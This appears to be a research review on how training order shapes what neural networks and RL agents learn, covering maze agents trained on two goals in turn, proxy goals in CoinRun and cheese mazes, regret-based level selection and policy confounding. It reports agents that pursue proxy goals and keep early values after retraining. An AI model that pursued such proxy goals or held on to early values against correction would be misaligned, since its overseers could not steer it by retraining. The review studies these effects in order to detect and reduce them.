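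The networks improved on both kinds of puzzle when training switched between them every five problems, but only if the feature that didn't matter had the same value in every puzzle.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, compared blocked with mixed training on a simpler task, in which a network learned to sort items into two categories from 16 examples of each. When all the examples of the first category came before those of the second, accuracy on the first category collapsed during the second block. Mixing the examples prevented this, whether or not a simple rule defined the categories.

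Russin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. They first trained a network on many sorting tasks whose examples were grouped by category. The network then did better on new tasks with simple rules when those examples were also grouped. This advantage came from the kind of tasks used in the earlier training, so it is not a general property of networks.

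The two kinds of learning also interact. When the network could solve a new task from the examples in its input, it made few errors, and its weights changed little. Otherwise, larger errors changed the weights more, and forgetting returned if the examples came in blocks. An ability the network had acquired earlier thus reduced later learning in the weights, much as in blocking.

### Curricula that make little difference

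A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. If early lessons generally persisted, networks trained with different curricula should often perform differently after training. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 networks for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) and found little sign of such differences in standard image classification.

In one study, researchers ranked images from easiest to hardest by how reliably networks that had not trained on them classified them correctly. They began training with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection, and added the rest over time on one of 180 schedules. After 35,200 updates on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, none of the three orders was significantly better than ordinary training.

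Networks that began with the hardest images learned to classify hard images sooner than other networks did, but this had no clear effect on their final accuracy. Starting with easy images did improve results when training was limited to 1,760 or 352 updates, and when some of the training labels were wrong.

Final accuracy is only a rough measure of entrenchment, however. Two networks can reach the same score by using different features, as Lubana and colleagues' networks could on test images without boxes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the first images also generally stayed in the training set as others were added, and the right answers never changed. Their results are therefore good evidence that order seldom has a lasting effect on performance in ordinary training, but weak evidence about which features the networks use.

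Language models usually see each piece of text only once during training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They presented the same texts in random order or sorted by one of three measures, such as the age at which people typically learn the words. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases under every ordering.

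The sorted orders made training more stable in the smaller models, but by 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed. In a small model, reversing one of the orders removed much of its advantage in accuracy. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so Elgaar and Amiri could not attribute the effects to difficulty alone.

A smaller experiment came closer to teaching one thing after another. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a language model in five successive stages to design neural networks, then repeated the training with the stages in random order. The random order matched the planned curriculum's best scores at three of the five stages. It scored clearly lower at another, 0.258 against 0.322, and its results fluctuated more during training. The comparison used only one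 random order and one seed.

### When an early feature persists

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the later training contained. If an early feature remains present and correct, training produces no error that would reduce the network's reliance on it. The network should rely on the feature less once later training contradicts it, at a speed that depends on how often the two disagree. Even then, the feature may keep some weight, as the shortcut did in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

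The outcome is harder to predict when the early feature is absent from later training. Lubana and colleagues' networks still followed the box after fine-tuning without it, but Russin and colleagues' network forgot the first category during a second block without it. That block had only one right answer, so the network could remove its errors by giving that answer for every item, including those from the first category. Lubana and colleagues' networks kept the same ten classes and had already learned something about the objects, so they could learn the new data without changing how they responded to a box.

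An absent feature therefore seems more likely to persist if the network can meet the new demands without changing the weights it depends on. Separate pathways or outputs should help preserve it, while a narrow shared layer like the one in Barak and Loewenstein's networks should make forgetting more likely. Larger steps also tend to weaken an early advantage, both in Kim and Lee's pathways and in the fine-tuning experiments.

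Completely reversing the right answers contradicts early learning most directly, and it poses a particular problem for deep linear networks. In the two-layer example, A's contribution is u² when the weights are balanced, so it can fall to zero but never become negative. According to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), reversal learning fails in theory in such a network because training heads for a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. Reversal learning succeeds if the two layers start with weights of different sizes. The failure therefore depends on an exact balance, which small disturbances would usually break.

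Early learning can even make a reversal easier. In *Do Mice Grok?* (2024), a network learned to sort inputs into two classes, and then the labels were swapped. With training limited to the output layer, this network learned the swapped labels faster than one with random features, which never reached a low error. It stopped giving the old answers but kept the features it had used to produce them, and those features sped up the new learning. A trace of early learning in the representation therefore does not necessarily mean that an early goal is resisting change.

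A direct test of the two-layer prediction would train a network on one cue, add a better cue that occasionally disagrees with it, and compare the result with a network that had both cues from the start. None of these experiments does this. Unlike agents, the networks in these experiments also had no control over which examples they saw next.

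## Maze agents trained on two goals in turn

Brown and Young's maze experiments come closest to testing blocking in agents that act for themselves. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape and then another, and compared these agents' later choices with those of agents that had a different first goal or none. The old goal kept much of its value, and a feature shared by both goals hindered learning about a new feature. But in the runs behind these findings, the second stage of training gave the agents no reason to give up the old goal, which limits what can be concluded from its survival.

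### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8×8 grid in which every square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent and the goal object start on random empty squares, and a program discards mazes in which any empty square is unreachable. Unlike in CoinRun, the goal's location can't serve as a proxy because it varies randomly, so the agent has to find the object by its appearance.

The training goals come in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 possible objects. An agent that trains on red diamonds always sees the colour and the shape together, so the two are redundant cues, like the wall and the coin in the toy critic. It can collect every reward by going to red things, diamonds, or any object.

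The agent sees the maze as a 128×128-pixel image. Its convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, has 4.8 million weights. The actor, which picks one of four moves, and the critic share most of the network. Brown and Young trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can shift the action probabilities. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Agents trained for a second stage kept their weights and received a new goal.

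They trained 298 agents, 108 of them in mazes that contained only the goal. The other 190 also encountered distractors, second objects that the agent has to pass over in favour of the goal.

### From choices to scores

After training, each agent faced mazes with two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which of them it reached, if either. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

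They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points for A therefore means that the agent chooses A over B about 76 per cent of the time. Reaching neither object is treated as a third option with a fixed score of zero. If an agent reaches A in 60 per cent of tests, B in 20 per cent and neither in 20 per cent, A wins by 75 to 25 against both B and "neither", while B ties with "neither". A negative score means that the agent tends to ignore the object.

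A feature's score is the average over all the objects that have it. The tests for an agent trained on red diamonds include red crosses and blue diamonds, which makes it possible to score color and shape separately even though they always appeared together in training.

A single score per object is a fair summary only if the agent's choices are consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in almost 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Other maze agents have seemed less consistent. Dorn et al. found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice among them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues.

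*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports a similar result from studying a network's internals. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network to find cheese that always lay in the top right 5×5 corner of a maze. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, and the network represented these goals redundantly, in many places. Brown and Young averaged their scores over mazes, so the scores would not reveal a preference that depends on the layout. The averages are enough to compare agents with different training histories, but they don't show that an agent's network contains a single ranking of objects.

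### What the second goal changed

Agents trained on only one goal already weighted its two features unevenly. They tended to weight shape more than colour, and the cross was the most salient shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the lowest average score. These are cases of overshadowing, since both features were present from the first episode.

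Agents trained on two goals in turn kept values from the first. One agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. It learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on red crosses did not have. To test this across the whole set, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal included a feature absent from the second with agents trained the same way except that another feature replaced it. The feature scored much higher if it had been part of the first goal, whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

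When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature even more in the second stage, and the new feature gained less value. An agent trained on another red shape and then on red crosses ended up valuing red more, and crosses far less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young call these effects value strengthening and value inhibition.

Long training can't fully explain why the agents learned less in their second stage, though it might reduce a network's ability to learn. Brown and Young also compared agents whose two goals shared a feature with agents whose first goal had something else in its place. Both groups trained in two stages, so a general loss of the ability to learn should have affected both. But the new feature was worth much less to the agents that already knew the shared one than to the other group.

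The training curves suggest how this happens. An agent's reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it did not fall, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning about crosses, so further updates have little to improve. An effect much like blocking can therefore appear in an agent's choices as well as its predictions.

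Strengthening and inhibition together make the order of the goals matter. Brown and Young compared pairs of agents that trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. If the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less when it belonged to the second goal than when it belonged to the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

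Brown and Young built a small model to predict these preferences from only a description of the training. They call the method latent policy gradients, because it simulates policy-gradient training on ten hidden, or latent, numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

The model describes an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature that it has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is

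v = φ·Sw

Here w holds the ten latent numbers and S is a table of saliences. The diagonal entries of S set how fast each feature gains value, and the other entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. An agent alone with the object pursues it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).

To simulate a stage of training, the model takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on the probability of reaching the goal plus an entropy bonus of size τ. The next stage starts from the resulting value of w. The model then predicts a choice for every pair of test objects. An outer loop compares these predictions with the agents' real choices and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the mismatch. The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

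Because of the entropy bonus, the goal's value stops rising at 1/τ. If training on a goal without distractors continues until then, the result is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the target and the goal's current value. The rest of the formula divides that gap among the features. The resulting update is a projection, the shortest move to the target. If all features are equally salient and independent, the features present share the gap equally and absent features keep their values, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

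If all features have equal salience and start at zero, and the target is 1, training on red diamonds brings red and diamond to 1/2 each. When the goal changes to red crosses, the new goal is already worth 1/2 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 1/2 equally, so the agent finishes with 3/4 for red, 1/2 for diamond and 1/4 for cross. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 1/2. In the reverse order, the agent finishes with 3/4 for red, 1/2 for cross and 1/4 for diamond.

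In the first of these orders, a red cross is worth 1 at the end of training and a red diamond is worth 5/4. Given both, the agent should slightly prefer the diamond, its old goal, to the cross it has just trained on, choosing the diamond in about 56 per cent of the cases in which it picks either. The second stage would not have revealed this preference, because the training mazes never contained both.

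Blue diamonds and red crosses have no feature in common, so each training stage closes its own gap of 1, and all four features end at 1/2 whichever goal comes first. This matches the experiment, in which the order made a clear difference only for goals that shared a feature.

The effect of order in the model also depends on training in blocks. If an agent with the red goals keeps switching between them, each new stage corrects part of the imbalance left by the previous one. The values approach 2/3 for red and 1/3 for each shape, and the original order stops mattering.

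Unequal saliences make inhibition stronger for some pairs. In the fitted model, the training features have strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Shape is therefore stronger than colour only on average, since blue and red are both stronger than the diamond. With the fitted saliences, but still starting from zero with a target of 1, the cross reaches 0.67 when the agent trains only on red crosses and 0.25 when it trains on red diamonds first. When the agent trains on red crosses first and red diamonds second, the cross finishes at 0.58.

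### How much the order explains

To find out which parts of the model matter, Brown and Young fitted versions that lacked one part or another. One version ignores the order of the stages, and another, called memoryless, uses only the last stage. The loss in the table is the average mismatch (KL divergence) between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes, with zero being a perfect match. For the middle column, they fitted the models to agents with one training stage and then used them to predict the choices of agents with two. The last column gives the percentage of pairs for which the model correctly predicted the favourite, again excluding near ties.

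| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, predicting two-stage agents | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in order | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 87.7 |
| Order ignored | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 87.1 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 77.3 |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | – |

An agent's first goal clearly matters to its later choices. Leaving that goal out of the model raises the loss by 0.0528, while leaving out only the order of the goals raises it by 0.0021, about a twenty-fifth as much. On agents held back from the fitting, the loss is 0.1532 with the order included and 0.1554 without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either. The loss rises by 0.0252 if the model doesn't allow for training on one feature to affect another.

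The worked example helps to explain why the gap is so small. A model that learns red diamonds and red crosses together arrives at the same values as endless switching: 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. These are all within 1/6 of the values from the model that follows the order. The memoryless model makes a much larger error by giving the diamond a value of 0 instead of 1/2. The small effect of order can appear only in agents with two stages, and mainly in those whose goals share a feature, so averaging over all 298 agents dilutes it.

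When the order-blind model is fitted to two-stage agents, its saliences can also adjust to offset part of the error from ignoring order. Fitting the saliences to one-stage agents alone prevents this, and in that test, ignoring order adds about a fifth as much error as ignoring the first stage altogether. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but explain a relatively small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture them fully.

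A better model is possible. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting them from its training, gives a loss of 0.1247. Fitting a separate value for every object lowers the loss to 0.0921, so no model that only adds up the values of colours and shapes can fully explain an agent's choices.

### A value that nothing trained away

The survival of an early goal shows resistance to correction only if later training penalized pursuing that goal. The agents trained without distractors never faced such a penalty. Once their goal changed from blue diamonds to red crosses, their mazes contained no diamonds and nothing blue, so they couldn't lose reward by going to the wrong object. In the projection formula, no update changes the old values. The same problem applies to Lubana and colleagues' image networks, which still relied on the box after fine-tuning without it.

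The second stage could still have erased the first goal by accident, as happened in Barak and Loewenstein's puzzle networks, because it changed weights that both goals depended on. The maze experiments show that this kind of forgetting was limited.

The evidence on inhibition is limited in a similar way. During a second stage on red crosses, every object is both red and a cross, so the two cues never disagree and ε is 0. The cross is therefore redundant, and by the half-life calculation it should stay blocked until the cues start to disagree.

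A red diamond placed in the same maze as a distractor would supply those disagreements. Red would then point to both objects and only the shape would tell them apart, so the cross would be the better cue. Brown and Young extended their model to such mazes. If π_g is the probability of choosing the goal and π_d that of choosing the distractor, an update changes the feature values, for equal saliences, in proportion to

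(1 − π_g) × goal features − π_d × distractor features

Suppose an agent has finished training on red diamonds, values red and the diamond shape at 1/2 each, and now has to choose a red cross over a red diamond. At first it picks the red cross with probability 0.31, the red diamond with probability 0.51 and neither with probability 0.19. The cross shape gains value in proportion to 0.69, and the diamond shape loses value in proportion to 0.51. Both objects are red, so the gain and loss for red mostly cancel, and its value rises only in proportion to 0.19. The next table shows the final values if training continues until the updates vanish, again with a target of 1.

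| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross alone | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross with red diamond as distractor | 0.87 | −0.29 | 1.16 |
| Only red cross with red diamond as distractor | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |

With the distractor, the first stage no longer limits the value the agent learns for the cross, an effect called unblocking. That value ends slightly higher than it does without the first stage. The old goal keeps a small advantage because red and diamond are also both worth more than they are to an agent that had no first stage. Given a choice between the two objects, the agent that had the first stage would pick the red cross 81 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the agent that did not. If its second stage had no distractor, the agent that had the first stage would pick the red cross 44 per cent of the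 time. In the model, most of the old goal's influence therefore depends on the absence of any conflict in the second stage, and only a little remains after correction.

Real agents might be slower to change. The fitted τ of 0.698 corresponds to agents that pursue a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time, and a policy that random often tries the alternative. A policy that almost never tries it receives very small corrections, as the two-action example showed. The model also follows the average gradient, so it leaves out chance variation in the mazes an agent meets and the moves it tries.

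Brown and Young's agents with distractors provide a partial check on the model. With its settings fitted only to agents that never met a distractor, the model predicted the choices of those that did with a loss of 0.1535, compared with 0.1577 for the order-blind version and 0.1900 for the memoryless one. So its treatment of rejected objects also works for agents it was not fitted to. The memoryless version's disadvantage is smaller here than over all agents, as expected if distractors weaken old values, but it would also be smaller if more of these agents had only one stage.

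These runs do not show whether old values resist correction, because Brown and Young's comparisons for persistence, strengthening, inhibition and order all use agents trained without distractors. A direct test would compare agents whose first goal returns as the distractor in the second stage with agents that have the same second stage but no earlier training with that object. It would also have to record how often each agent went to the old goal during the second stage, since only agents that go there lose reward for it. If the first group still valued the old goal more after many mistakes that lowered its reward, that would be evidence of resistance.

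### One random seed for each training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random elements of a run. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that results can depend heavily on the seed. They followed up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents trained to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Those agents appeared to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

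Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut the processor time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line in the test was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

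The agents that chose the green line had probably not learned about shape. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that uses the green grid will also detect a green line, whereas one that uses the red grid will detect the yellow gem but not the green line. In mazes with a black background, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference explained 56 per cent of the variation in the second.

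Some agents did not fit any pattern. For example, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating capably.

This matters most for Brown and Young's individual examples. The seed could partly explain why one agent kept its preference for blue diamonds, as well as any difference between two agents trained on the same goals in opposite orders. Their main findings are more reliable because each is an average over many agents, which should largely cancel out chance differences between runs. Repeated runs would still be needed to determine how often a given training history leads to persistence, and whether a few agents behave very differently from the rest.

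The ranking of shape above colour could well change with a different set of colours and shapes, because the strength of a feature depends on how it appears in the pixels, as with black against black walls. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use only one of the three grids, which avoids the confusion that yellow caused but does not remove this dependence. They attribute the ranking to the known tendency of convolutional networks to classify by shape.

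### Related work on language models

No other team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026, but several are studying how training histories shape language models. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, wants to find starting points for reinforcement learning that will keep a model aligned with its designers' intentions. It warns in its agenda that misalignment acquired during reinforcement learning for capabilities may be hard to remove. The maze results give some support to the hope that early values can last, but only if later training does not penalise them.

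Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from a list of its goals, whereas measuring these pressures could help show whether training was pushing against an old trait at all.

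*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to the maze design, as it trained language models on two preferences in turn. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, without trial and error. Some models learned to prefer harmless answers and then helpful ones, and others learned the two preferences in the reverse order. The two aims partly conflicted. After training on harmlessness alone, a model picked the more helpful answer only 38.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

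Here the second stage did conflict with the first, and the first preference weakened but did not disappear. Its strength, measured by the margin between better and worse answers, fell by 23.6 per cent when harmlessness was trained first and by 68.8 per cent when helpfulness was. Order may not explain the difference between these drops, because the two preferences may differ in how strongly they conflict with later training or in how firmly a model learns them.

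## Proxy goals that fail only in rare training levels

In most of Brown and Young's maze comparisons, agents earned no extra reward for dropping the old goal in the second stage of training. Other teams have trained agents on levels where the proxy usually works but sometimes fails, so pursuing the intended goal earns slightly more reward. Whether an agent learns the intended goal depends heavily on how often the proxy fails and on whether the training method selects more levels where it fails.

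### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agents generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran on to the end. The team then trained more agents, randomising the coin's position in a different fixed share of levels for each. Randomising it in 2 per cent of levels made agents much less likely to reach the end without the coin, and larger shares made this less likely still.

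The agents had even less evidence against running right than this figure suggests, because doing so often leads to the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If the 59 per cent also applied to Langosco and colleagues' levels, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in about 0.8 per cent of training levels when 2 per cent had randomly placed coins, losing an average of 0.08 points out of 10.

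Langosco and colleagues also examined what the actor and the critic had learned when the coin never moved. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The end wall influenced its predictions at least as much as the coin did. If the actor had also relied on the wall, it should have stopped there, but when the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to keep running in the same direction. This fits the earlier calculation that a critic's division of credit need not carry over to the policy.

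How far the reward moves also matters. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of a level was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues, however, placed cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and their agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region that could hold the cheese was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese and loses little time finding it.

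### What average return and worst-case regret permit

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that pursuing a proxy goal can barely lower an agent's average return if the proxy rarely fails in training. Let ε be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy there can lower the agent's return by more than a margin C. Suppose that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training, which never finds the exact optimum, may stop at any policy whose average return is within δ of the best.

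A policy that pursues the proxy in every level is also optimal for the intended goal in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so its average return is at most ε below the best. If ε ≤ δ, training may therefore stop at this policy. If a share β of levels is distinguishing once the agent is in use, the policy loses more than βC on average. For example, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards.

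The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it will occur. A policy that pursues the intended goal also satisfies the condition. Which kind of policy training produces depends on factors such as salience, which the theorem does not cover.

The second theorem concerns regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets there:

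G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize a policy's regret in its worst level. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within δ of this minimum has a regret of at most δ in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels. If δ is below C, this rules out any policy whose regret exceeds C in even one level.

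Averaging multiplies the reward lost to the proxy by ε, while taking the worst case does not. The guarantee still requires that training can reach the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward is correct in them. If the agent sees only part of a level, the guarantee weakens, because there may be no single policy that is best in all the levels that look the same to the agent.

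Maximising the worst-case return would not work as well. The lowest return comes from levels that no agent can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled off, and the agent learns nothing from these. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in one of their maze tasks, about 80 per cent of the selected levels were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on levels where no agent could have done better.

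### How many distinguishing levels random training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in 13 × 13 mazes with three tasks. In the first, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense in ordinary levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in distinguishing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

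The standard method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The regret methods use a second program, the adversary, to select levels with high regret. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which agents learned the true goal. The lowest nonzero share tested was 0.001 per cent.

| Training method | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
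|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels from a fixed mix | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Regret methods, estimated regret | 1% or less | under 1% | level editing did worse than random levels |
| Level editing, exact regret | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Below these thresholds, agents trained on random levels still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal. In the corner task, agents misgeneralised even when 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. A run with the settings used for that task samples about 1.6 million levels, so this share amounts to about 16,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random.

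Training for longer helped somewhat. In the dish task, agents trained on random levels with a 0.1 per cent share of distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret methods achieved in 200 million. This is roughly what the half-life calculation implies, since the old cue's decay depends on the number of disagreements. Matching the number of distinguishing levels in a 200-million-step run at 1 per cent takes 2,000 million steps at 0.1 per cent and 20,000 million at 0.01 per cent. The agents with the smallest shares may therefore still have been learning, but too slowly to notice.

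The results also depended on how salient the dish was. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six identical grids showed the dish while only one showed the cheese. In a linear learner, six copies of an input together gain weight six times as fast as one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. Adding copies made agents trained on random levels much more likely to go for the dish, but had little effect on agents trained with the regret methods. The 1 per cent threshold in the table is therefore specific to one way of presenting the dish.

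### The adversary as a form of unblocking

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two kinds of adversary. The simpler one, PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels from the store, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited versions with high regret.

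While an agent follows the proxy, its regret is low in levels where the proxy works and much higher in levels where it fails. The adversary therefore increases the share of distinguishing levels in training. This is a form of unblocking, because the old cue's predictions are now wrong more often. In the two-cue critic, raising the disagreement rate from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent would shorten the old cue's half-life a hundredfold. As the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret in the distinguishing levels falls, and the adversary gains less by selecting them.

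In an unblocking experiment, the experimenter decides when the old cue will fail, whereas the adversary has to find failures. PLR⊥ can only replay levels that random sampling has produced. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make more distinguishing levels from any that random sampling produced. At a share of 0.001 per cent, an ACCEL run of 200 million steps samples only about 16 distinguishing levels, which was enough when ACCEL used exact regret values.

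When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to put the cheese anywhere, agents learned the intended goal even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. The cues always agreed in that mix, and the edits created levels where they disagreed. This works only if the designers know how to vary the levels in the relevant way and can supply the right reward for the new levels.

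### Where the regret methods fail

According to the theorem, the share of distinguishing levels should not affect minimax-regret training. It did in the experiments, because real adversaries are imperfect. Every method except ACCEL with exact regret had a threshold share below which agents misgeneralised, since an adversary that rarely or never encounters distinguishing levels has few or none to select.

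Estimating regret is a more serious problem. The exact values came from a program that worked out the best route through each maze, which is impossible for most real tasks. The practical estimator takes the highest return achieved on the level so far in training and subtracts the current policy's average return. If the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never achieved more than 1 and now averages 1, the estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2. The adversary would then pass over a level that could correct the agent.

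This probably explains the poor result for ACCEL with estimated regret in keys and chests. In a level with only three chests, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the estimator misses much of the regret. Unlike in the other two tasks, the adversary with estimated regret selected distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling would. Giving ACCEL more freedom to edit levels made the results worse, apparently because it then generated more variants of levels whose regret it had misestimated.

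Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem worsens in larger environments. Their own measure, Maximised Negative Advantage, identified such levels better. They aimed to improve performance in difficult levels generally, so whether their measure also helps against proxy goals has yet to be tested.

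Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels made agents reliable in more positions, but even after successful training, some agents still failed in some positions. A good average score can hide these failures. The maps of these results show only one random seed for each training condition.

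### How an agent's behaviour hides disagreements

In keys and chests, the adversary lacked evidence partly because the agent rarely did well enough to show what was possible. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies a related problem, called policy confounding, that can arise even if designers put no proxy into the levels. An agent that settles into a routine can make two cues agree that would otherwise often disagree.

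In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze. The far end has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, and loses 1 point for reaching the other and 0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, so at first the agent has to remember it. If the agent learns to take an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, it can then tell from its position what the signal was, and can forget the signal without losing any reward.

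Suau and colleagues define this formally. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent's representation keeps. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of mismatch affects predictions of what comes next. The left side is the reward that the agent observes while it follows its policy. The "do" on the right means that someone sets the contents of Φ(s) directly, whatever route the agent would normally have taken. An agent that remembers only its position always observes a reward of 1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone put it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

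To test whether this happens, the team trained agents in the normal maze and evaluated them in one with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. The agents could still tell which goal was right from the signal, but no longer from their position. With PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, the return in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents committed to their usual paths. Their return in the normal maze stayed high, so nothing in training revealed the decline.

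This is nearly the reverse of entrenchment. The agents' early success on ice suggests that they first relied on the signal, which was the better cue, and switched to relying on their position once their own behaviour had made the signal redundant.

Agents that kept learning from older experience did better. DQN, a method that stores past experience and trains on samples from it, still worked on ice when its store held 100,000 steps, but got worse when it held 10,000. Exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so the smaller store would have lost all its exploratory experience by about step 30,000. With the smaller store, DQN did not decline if it continued to take random actions 10 per cent of the time. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones worked in the icy maze.

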